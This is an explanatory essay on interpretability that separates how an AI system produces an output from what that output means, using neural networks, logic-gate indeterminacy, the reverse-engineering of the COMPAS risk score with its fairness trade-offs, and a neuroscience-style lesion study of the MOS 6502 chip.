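# Tracing how an AI system produced an output and finding out what the output means

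## Two questions about an output: how it was produced and what it means

Reverse engineering an AI system means working out how it turns inputs into outputs by studying the finished system, without design documents. Researchers have to work this way because most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour is shaped by training on data rather than written line by line by a programmer. Someone who has to rely on an output, or wants to contest it, usually needs to know more than how it was produced. A woman whose mammogram comes back marked "dense" may be curious how the software arrived at the word, but she will want to know what the word means for her health and whether there was a good reason for it. People confuse the question of how a system produced an output with the question of what the output means, partly because the English word "why" covers both.

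### What a neural network is

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic. Its basic part, the unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function. For two inputs x₁ and x₂:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Suppose both weights are 1, b is −1.5, and f gives 1 for a positive sum and 0 for anything else. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.5, so the activation is 1. Any other combination of 0s and 1s gives a negative sum, so the activation is 0.

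Engineers arrange units in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the input is text. A separate program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

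The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them automatically. It feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with more examples, often many millions of times. At first, the desired output for a language model is the token that came next in some existing text.

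This is why the makers of a network can know exactly how they built it but very little about how it works. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) discusses an 18-layer network that judges breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. Trained on 41,479 mammograms, it agreed with expert assessment 77% of the time across four categories of tissue in testing, and later 90% of the time in a hospital. The developers could print out all of its weights, about eleven million, and the printout would contain the whole procedure, but a radiologist would learn nothing from it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) also observes that deep networks are hard to understand even for the people who build them.

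The philosopher John Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) distinguishes fathomable, intelligible and tractable systems. A system is fathomable if a person can take in the entire model at once and step through the calculation. A long list of rules is too big for that, but it is intelligible because a person can still inspect it bit by bit. A deep network is merely tractable, because each of its operations is definite and computable, but so many inputs interact in so many non-linear ways that following the operations does not reveal how the inputs affect the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the causal parts inside trained networks, hope to understand these networks better than that.

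### Three senses of "meaning"

Suppose one activation in the middle of the mammogram network goes up whenever the image contains a large white area. The activation could represent white pixels, dense tissue, or perhaps a make of scanner that produces brighter images. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction that philosophers have long used for such cases. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the information, here the activation, and the content is what the vehicle stands for. Network researchers use "feature" for both, which is unhelpful because someone can locate a vehicle exactly and still be unsure of its content. Philosophers still disagree about what makes an internal state stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

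To understand the word "dense" on her report, however, the patient has to know the scale that radiologists use and what a place on that scale implies for her. Numbers can be even harder to interpret than words. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) starts with a woman called Lucie, who has a credit score of 550 and asks what the number means. The book approaches her question through externalism, the view that what an expression means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as how a community uses it. If externalists are right, inspecting the inside of the scoring program could never, on its own, settle what 550 means.

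People also ask what somebody meant *by* doing something, when they want to know the reason or motive. The mammogram network might have classed the tissue as dense because much of the image was white. That would be a reason of sorts, but it would be odd to call it a motive. Talk of motives is harder to dismiss when an AI system pursues a task over hours and many steps.

These senses can differ in a single case. If one scanner's brighter images led the system to output "dense," the word would still mean the same thing to the patient, and it might even be true. But the internal state behind it would represent the scanner, and the reason for the output would be bad.

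### A gate that computes AND, or OR

Even a complete trace of how a system produced an output can leave open what the output means. A simple example is the electronic gate that Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe in *The indeterminacy of computation*. It has two inputs and one output, and works with two voltage ranges, low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. To do logic with the gate, somebody has to decide which voltage range stands for "true".

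| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with high = true | Reading with high = false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high voltage means true, the gate computes AND, because the result is true only when both inputs are. If low voltage means true, it computes OR, because one true input is enough. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950. Similarly, the small unit with weights of 1 and a constant of −1.5 computes AND if 1 means true and OR if 0 means true.

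Measuring the gate would not show which function it computes, because the first three columns contain all the physical facts and both readings fit them perfectly. Fresco and colleagues go further and think there may be no fact about which function it computes.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst replies that the physical voltages themselves determine which computation a device performs. This restores a single answer, but Fresco and colleagues reject it because of its consequences. An AND gate that runs on water pressure would compute a different function from an electrical one, and so would a gate that works between 50 and 100 volts compared with one that works between 0 and 10. The concept AND was meant to describe what such devices have in common.

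The ambiguity has limits. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is still a NOT gate if the labels are swapped. Fresco and colleagues point to a theorem that extends this to any circuit built only from parts that swapping the labels leaves unchanged. An observer also can't assign arbitrary inputs and outputs to a physical object, because the table of voltages is an empirical hypothesis that voltmeter readings can refute.

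### Explaining, understanding and giving reasons

Wilhelm Dilthey, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, made a similar distinction among the sciences. Natural scientists explain events by finding causes and laws, while historians and readers of literature try to understand what a letter or a statute meant to the people concerned, going back and forth between the detail and the whole. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) applies this tradition of interpretation, called hermeneutics, to deep learning, in part to demystify the idea of human-like AI. A network's output is hard to classify under Dilthey's distinction because it is an event inside a machine and often also a sentence that someone reads.

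David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, divided explanation into three levels. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps and the representations they work on, and the hardware level covers the physical parts. For a cash register, these are addition, the procedure of adding digits and carrying, and the wheels or chips. For the AND/OR gate, the hardware explanation is complete, but the computational one is in doubt. Marr did not expect this scheme to work for everything in nature. He made an exception for systems of many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and Zerilli counts deep networks among them. If Zerilli is right, there may be no short account of what a network does at any level.

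Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict from its physical make-up. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed; a diagram of a chainsaw's moving parts is enough to predict what the chainsaw will do. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move by tracking the electrons would take an absurd amount of work. In Zerilli's version of the example, someone who assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules can rank the 20 or 30 available moves and expect one of the best four.

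Talk of reasons and motives belongs to the intentional stance, which deserves some suspicion because successful predictions are enough to justify it. The stance leaves open whether anything inside the machine corresponds to the "belief" or the "desire". Dennett is content to speak of patterns, whereas Jerry Fodor took beliefs to be real internal states. So if a person claims that an AI system did something *in order to* reach a goal, good predictions would support the claim in Dennett's sense, but supporting it in Fodor's sense requires evidence about the system's internal states.

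The word "reason" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a cause or a justification. For example, a bank turns down an applicant because of a clerical error in her file, and it later turns out that her income was too low anyway. The error caused the refusal, but her low income justifies it. A justification supports an output as correct or fair, whether or not it helped produce that output.

Zerilli argues that people who must judge an automated decision mostly need a justifying explanation, which may omit the machine's inner workings or even idealize them heavily. The explanation should have roughly the form of beliefs and goals, and it should let people predict what the system will do in other cases. His main argument is that software doing an official's job should, other things being equal, meet the same standard as a human official. When a council bans tall buildings, citizens want to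 know the two or three considerations that decided the vote, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin want a readable explanation to rest on a faithful account of how the system works.

Zerilli wants the cited factors to have been at work in the decision, and he checks this by testing whether they predict it. But if income and postcode are closely correlated among a bank's applicants, either will predict refusals about equally well, even though only the postcode may enter the calculation. Which one does matters a great deal to the applicant. Zerilli also sets deception aside because the systems he has in mind, networks trained to match labelled examples, are too simple to have hidden motives. That is reasonable for a risk score, but it does not automatically apply to a language model that writes out reasons for its own answers.

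According to Erasmus and colleagues, Maya Krishnan argues in "Against Interpretability" that searching for definitions of interpretability is a mistake, because it reduces every problem that opaque networks cause to the problem of making them transparent, when other remedies exist. This seems right in the case of a lender suspected of refusing loans unfairly, since an investigator can compare refusal rates between groups without examining the network's internals. Erasmus and colleagues find the point compelling but still want a definition, because researchers use the word "interpretability" in so many ways.

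### Two definitions of interpretation

Broniatowski (2021) draws on psychology to distinguish explanation from interpretation. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), he says that an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation places the output in context so that a person can act on it. His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal program detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

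In his medical example, a program estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. Explaining the recommendation means listing the patient's symptoms, multiplying each by its coefficient, and adding the results to get the probability. This calculation doesn't show whether 10% is a lot, so the doctor also needs an interpretation. Here, the interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, that they could have unpleasant side effects, and that needless prescriptions breed resistance that harms other people. Each of these statements draws on values and background knowledge that are not in the formula. A doctor may also overrule the program for a patient who is unusually prone to infection.

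Erasmus and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science to argue that networks are already explainable, however large. On one standard account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. The mammogram network's output "dense" can be deduced from every weight and pixel value, the network's arithmetic, and the rule that the most probable category wins. More layers would make the deduction longer, but it would still be a deduction. They make the same argument for statistical and causal accounts of explanation. In their view, explanations become harder to understand as a network grows, though understanding also depends on the person. Interpretation helps by deriving an easier explanation from one that is hard to understand.

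There are several ways to do this. If an explanation mentions a variable *v*, and an investigation finds that *v* is the amount of white tissue in the image, one can replace *v* with "white tissue" throughout. One can also explain fewer cases. A network that has learned to output the absolute value |x| needs a rule with two branches, but for positive inputs alone the rule is f(x) = x. Erasmus and colleagues call an explanation local, relative to another, if the set of outcomes it covers is a subset of the other's. A third option is to replace the network f with a simpler function g whose outputs are nearly the same, meaning that the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))², summed over the inputs, is small. This requires care, because g can match f's outputs closely but compute them in an entirely different way.

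The two definitions differ even on what a person interprets, which is an output for Broniatowski and an explanation for Erasmus and colleagues. "Take the car to a mechanic" fully counts as an interpretation under the first definition but not under the second, because it doesn't clarify why the light came on. A simplified formula for a network meets the second definition even if no user learns from it what to do. Broniatowski's definition therefore suits questions about what an output means to its reader. The other definition mostly concerns the process that produced the output, though it also involves representation when it replaces *v* with "white tissue". Neither definition helps much with questions about motives.

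Erasmus and colleagues concede that their account lets in many explanations that nobody would find satisfying, and they accept this as a drawback of doing science. The drawback seems more serious outside science. The rules that implement the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Broniatowski quotes, require a lender to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender who sent the applicant a list of the model's weights would meet the deductive standard for explaining the refusal, but could hardly claim to have given her the principal reasons.

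### Whether anyone can describe a mechanism without interpreting it

There are serious grounds for doubting that a person can describe a mechanism first and ask what it means afterwards, as all these distinctions assume. Descriptions of mechanisms are full of words like "signal", "input" and "error", which already imply what a part is for. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, finds the ambiguity of the gate both in how somebody groups physical conditions into one state and in the later choice of which state to read as true.

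A circuit with three voltage levels illustrates the earlier choice. Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium in every other case. If we always treat high as true and reduce the three levels to two values, the circuit computes OR when we group medium with high and AND when we group medium with low. This time the two descriptions differ in how they divide voltages into states of the mechanism, rather than in swapping true and false.

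*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, uses the two-level gate to argue that what any logical system computes depends on a mapping supplied by an observer, and so computational structure alone cannot ground consciousness. "Any" is too strong if Fresco and colleagues are right that a NOT gate computes NOT under either labelling. A defender could reply that grouping voltages into states still depends on an observer, since the result about NOT gates concerns only the labels.

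Neural networks raise the same difficulty at a larger scale. A researcher can divide one into single units, patterns that spread over many units, or whole blocks of layers. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one of these divisions is the true one, though some researchers write as if it were. They note that biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without calling one of them the real level, and they think a division of a network should be judged by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They add that explaining a network by its features already involves representation, since it assigns contents to parts. Even Erasmus and colleagues, who want explanation to stand on its own, allow that a discipline decides for itself where a mechanistic explanation may stop. They stop at the network's units and ignore the chips underneath.

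So the objection is right about the vocabulary. I does not follow that the two questions are one.

A claim about how an output was produced predicts what will happen when someone changes a part, and whether the prediction holds doesn't depend on the part's name. A gate's table of voltages stays the same however the voltages are labelled, but whether the gate computes "AND" depends on the labels, so that name needs its own evidence.

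Some of that evidence lies outside the mechanism. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the philosopher Frances Egan discusses Shagrir's example of a system that connects two sensors to an arm. Observers call the system an OR gate when the arm moves if either sensor responds, and an AND gate when it moves only if both respond. The system has the same causal organization in both set-ups, so the difference in movement must come from its surroundings, although Shagrir holds that the two readings explain it. The two-level gate can do both. If an active sensor sends a high voltage and the arm moves on high, both sensors must respond to move it. If an active sensor sends a low voltage and the arm moves on low, one is enough. Fresco and colleagues similarly advise neuroscientists to look at neighbouring structures when measurements suggest that a brain structure computes a certain function, because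 facts about those neighbours may rule out rival readings.

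## A court risk score reconstructed from its outputs

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that American courts and parole boards have used to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. It is far simpler than a neural network, and its designers drew on years of sociological research rather than machine learning. Outsiders still had to reverse engineer it because its seller, Northpointe, which later traded as equivant, keeps the formula secret. According to a Dartmouth College press release, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the program had assessed more than a million people since 1998.

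The scores come from a questionnaire of 137 items, which the defendant answers or an official fills in from criminal records. The program combines some of the answers into a raw score and converts this to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Shortly before the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, its 2016 article on COMPAS, Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but it would not give them the calculation.

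### ProPublica's study of Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release. The reporters then matched each person to court records by name and date of birth. For most of the analysis, "recidivism" meant a new arrest within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

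In one part of the study, ProPublica tried to find out what drives the score by fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay fixed. The outcome was a medium or high score rather than a low one, and the factors were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. Among 6,172 defendants, the coefficient for being Black was 0.477. In this type of regression, that multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or about 1.6. The model's baseline defendant is a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later arrest. His chance of a higher score is about 18%, compared with about 26% for a Black man who is otherwise the same. This comparison is the source of ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher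 score.

The other part compared scores with what happened afterwards, in a slightly larger group:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% (805 of 1,795) had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who did reoffend, happened to 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones.

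Anyone can count the error rates from scores and arrests without assuming anything about the formula. But the regression is an attempt to describe how the program produces a score, so it can be wrong even if every number in the table is right.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in the data sets that ProPublica built for the two-year outcomes, so the rearrest rates in the table are best read as describing ProPublica's file, not the county. Researchers have repeatedly used the file to test new algorithms, and Bao, Zhou and colleagues complain in *It's COMPASlicated* that these researchers often do not consider how criminal justice works.

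### Subtracting age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives an equation for the violent crime score. The score is a weighted sum of the person's current age, their age at first arrest, and three subscales (history of violence, history of noncompliance, and work and education), each of which summarises several answers. Only the two ages have negative weights, so the subscales can only raise the score.

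This suggests a way to isolate age despite the missing answers. A person whose first arrest is the current one and who has the least risky answer to every question has the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the data contain such a person at most ages, then a plot of everyone's raw score against age will have a lower edge that shows the contribution of age alone. Under the guide's equation, this edge should be a straight line.

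The edge for the violence score falls by 0.205 points per year of age up to about 22, then by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48, and by 0.026 after that. The edge for general recidivism also flattens with age, but less sharply.

ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45) and treated everyone in a group as the same age. But on the reconstructed curve, an 18-year-old's violence score is about 0.9 points higher than a 24-year-old's, a difference as large as the drop between 24 and 39. If the Black defendants under 25 were on average younger than the white ones, ProPublica's regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint wrongly described ProPublica's model as linear in age, and the published paper corrects this. Readers could catch the mistake because ProPublica had released its code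 and data.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained four types of model to predict the remainder from age and criminal history, once with race as an input and once without. For general recidivism, the typical error of one of the better models was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. For violent recidivism, the errors were 0.452 and 0.443. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

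This undermines ProPublica's inference. If a model without race fits the scores almost as well as a model with it, neither model's good fit is evidence of whether the program uses race. The fit also doesn't show that the program ignores things correlated with race. An error of about 0.5 points leaves much of the score unexplained, and Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. A more informative approach, which they credit to a separate paper by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, is to collect all the models that approximate COMPAS well and report the highest and lowest reliance on race among them.

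Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's 2020 reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company called the equation in its guide a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. This reads more like a confirmation of the bent curve than a rebuttal. Another of its corrections was more damaging: the program counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had originally concluded that the scores depend only weakly on criminal history, which would be strange for a crime prediction tool. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history too. The weak dependence they first found may therefore have come partly from using the wrong inputs, and nobody outside the company could have known the inputs were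 wrong.

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. He knew which answer was wrong, but according to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not show that the error had affected his score.

### Why matching a score does not reveal its formula

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that two numbers, the defendant's age and total number of previous convictions, are enough to predict recidivism as well as COMPAS does. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, and the two-input model did almost as well.

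In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the risk score has six inputs, not 137, because most of the questionnaire is about a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 answers behind the violence score, so the company may be counting each subscale as one input. Equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their two-input model on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. That is a fair concern in general, but a model with two inputs has little room to memorise thousands of defendants, and other researchers have found simple models just as accurate on several data sets. Finally, the company said the result confirmed the quality of COMPAS, which is partly right, but the result also means that the secret part of COMPAS adds no visible accuracy.

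Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's success rate, which is a much weaker result than matching its scores, and it doesn't show that COMPAS computes something close to age and convictions. Two programs that are each right about 65 people in 100 could be wrong about different people, and in the extreme case they would disagree about 70 of the 100.

Even matching every known score would not be enough. Suppose that a secret formula may use the number of earlier arrests, p, and an answer about difficulty in finding work, j, on a scale from 0 to 3. An investigator has the records of four people and two candidate formulas:

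| Person | Arrests (p) | Difficulty finding work (j) | Formula A: 1 + 2p | Formula B: 1 + p + j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| New defendant | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both formulas fit the four records perfectly, but only B penalises people for being unable to find work. The new defendant, who has never been arrested, gets a 1 from A and a 4 from B. A thousand more records in which p equals j would not help the investigator choose between them. Statisticians say the data do not identify the formula in such a case. Real records are messier, but the difficulty is the same as with the bank applicants' income and postcode. It grows when some of the inputs are missing.

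Data on a person like the new defendant would settle the question, and someone who could run the program could invent such a person. They could fill in a questionnaire, change one answer at a time and see how the score changed. ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues could only study people the county had arrested. This is a limit of their data more than of black-box study, the study of a system through its inputs and outputs alone. But even running the program on every possible input would not reveal the steps of the calculation, since a program that doubles p and one that adds p to itself give the same result for every p. That difference matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know the steps inside a network, though a defendant has no reason to care about it.

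### What a score of 7 means

A score of 7 is a rank, not a 70% chance of another crime. The program compares the raw score with a local population, so the same answers could produce a 7 in one county and a 5 in another. As with Lucie's credit score of 550, understanding the score fully requires information from outside the program.

Interpreting the score also requires knowing what event it predicts. Northpointe's 2009 study defined recidivism as an arrest that leads to fingerprints, a charge and a filing. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested have committed no crime, so the score is at best an estimate of who will be arrested and charged again.

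A "high" score also meant a much greater risk of reoffending for men than for women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge could not have seen this difference from the word "high" alone. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the use of COMPAS, emphasising that the score was only advice and that judges could disregard it. It required reports to carry a notice that the company had refused to disclose how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues argue that this secrecy makes it hard for judges to adjust a score for facts missing from the database, such as a defendant having just joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who does not know how much age or past arrests contributed to the score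 would struggle to work out how far the new fact should lower it. Northpointe answered that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic and scoring, but Rudin and colleagues point out that it is the defendant's freedom, not the agency's, that depends on the score.

### Two definitions of fairness that cannot both hold

Northpointe mainly replied to ProPublica that the score is fair because it means the same thing for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own figures, the rearrest rates for defendants with a medium or high score were similar, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. An academic response, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. So the two sides accepted much the same numbers but disagreed about which to compare.

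*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the criteria that the two sides had in mind. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending, regardless of group. It has balanced error rates if both groups have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders who get a low score). Both seem like properties a fair score should have.

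They conflict when one group has a higher base rate, meaning that a larger share of its members reoffend. The table below uses invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people and a score with only two values, high and low. Half of Group A and 40% of Group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B, same calibration as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffended | 450 | 300 | 360 |
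| High score, did not reoffend | 300 | 200 | 360 |
| Low score, reoffended | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 200 | 400 | 240 |
| Reoffending after a high score | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Reoffending after a low score | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |

In the middle column, a high score means a 60% risk, just as it does in Group A. But innocent members of Group A are then almost twice as likely to get a high score as innocent members of Group B, which is the pattern ProPublica found. In the last column, Group B has the same error rates as Group A, which removes this difference. But a high score then means a 60% risk in Group A and a 50% risk in Group B, so a judge who treats the two alike is too hard on Group B.

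No cleverer choice of numbers would avoid this. Chouldechova shows that the quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of people with a high score who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too, unless everyone with a high score reoffends. In ProPublica's file, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. A score with equal PPV for both groups therefore had to have some gap in its error rates, although the equation does not determine the gap's exact size.

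Chouldechova also reports a related result by Kleinberg and co-authors that does not depend on the cutoff between high and low scores. They showed that a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across the two groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. As in the table, the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and neither was true in Broward County.

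This argument holds for any method of scoring, including a judge's hunch, so publishing the formula would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. For example, Rudin and colleagues found that a model anyone can fully understand, because it uses only a defendant's age, is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, although they use this finding to argue for transparency.

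Publishing the formula would have helped with other complaints too. The form includes a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and many people would object to a longer detention on those grounds, however well the answer predicts arrests. With the formula, they could have checked whether the answer affected the score. Rudin and colleagues also argue that letting people see and check the calculation is itself a form of fairness. By 2020, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. It continued to defend the product, and CUNY's teaching case *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists a 2024 company statement about "misconceptions" of COMPAS.

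The choice between the two definitions depends partly on how bad each mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly treating someone as dangerous. A county that believed the upper figure would set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. With a calibrated score, more of these would fall on innocent people in the group with the higher arrest rate. That rate may also be skewed, because bias in the justice system can distort the measurement of who reoffends, as a 2013 study quoted by ProPublica suggested.

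## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. This was the processor of the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Jonas and Kording could observe the chip completely, whereas ProPublica and its critics had only the scores that COMPAS produced and some of the inputs. If the methods work, they should reveal roughly what an electrical engineering student knows about the chip. The idea for this test came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

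A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It can run old video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", like those of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each one starting up.

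### What an engineer knows about the chip

The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by changing a number in one of its registers, which each store one byte. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder activates the arithmetic unit, which contains a row of one-bit adders. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. An engineer can explain how the outputs depend on the inputs at each of these levels, and often knows several other ways to build the same part.

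A game is a list of instructions in a separate memory. Nothing in the processor itself is about Donkey Kong.

### Removing one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do after that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which kept it switched on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

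| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Each of the 186 transistors in the second row seems necessary for one game and irrelevant to the other two. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that one of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that have no special connection to any game.

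A hypothetical fault in an adder shows how the mistake arises. In binary, 5 is 101, 2 is 010 and 1 is 001. Adding 5 and 2 requires no carrying, but adding 5 and 1 requires a carry out of the right-hand column. If a fault blocks that carry, the machine still gets 7 for the first sum but gets 4 for the second. A game that only needs 5 + 2 while starting up will start normally, but a game that needs 5 + 1 may crash. The broken part has the same job in both games, which is to carry a 1 into the next column. Removing it shows only which of the three games needed that carry before the first frame. If the experiment had included a fourth game, the same transistor might have stopped two of them. Jonas and Kording did have a fourth, Asteroids, but left it out because it did not reliably produce a picture.

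The other rows are just as hard to interpret. A transistor whose removal has no effect may be needed only later in the game, may have a neighbour that can do the same job, or may normally be on at the moments that matter. If removing a transistor stops all three games, that result might be as uninformative as the effect of removing a power cable.

Researchers who study neural networks use the same method and call it ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it with damage studies in neuroscience and lists the common versions: setting activations to zero, setting them to their average over many inputs, adding random noise, or swapping in activations from a different input. If the output changes, the part made a difference to that output under that particular change. This is causal evidence, but it reveals little about the part's job. Ablation can also be hard to interpret because, as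 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, single units often carry information about several concepts, so removing one can disturb several things at once.

### Wiring, recordings and patterns

Jonas and Kording also analysed the chip without damaging it. An algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections found several "types", including ones that hold a stored value and ones that mostly invert a signal. These groupings were partly informative, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the differences came from the surrounding wiring.

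They next plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel that the system had most recently drawn. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve and use it to argue that a neuron represents something, such as the angle of a line. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness, and they suspected that both brightness and switching varied with the stage of the game. Anyone who concluded that these transistors represent brightness would have been wrong, even though the recordings were perfect.

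The correlations between transistors were misleading in a different way. Most pairs in a sample of 64 showed little or no correlation, even though the transistors were not acting independently. If they had been, the number switching on together would have followed a quite different distribution from the one Jonas and Kording observed. This can happen with as few as three units. Suppose the first two are 0 or 1 at random, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ, as in the sum column of a one-bit adder. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, yet the number of 1s is always 0 or 2. Brain recordings also combine weak correlations between pairs with strong overall coordination. Since a chip with very simple interactions has the same pattern, we can learn little from it about what the parts are doing.

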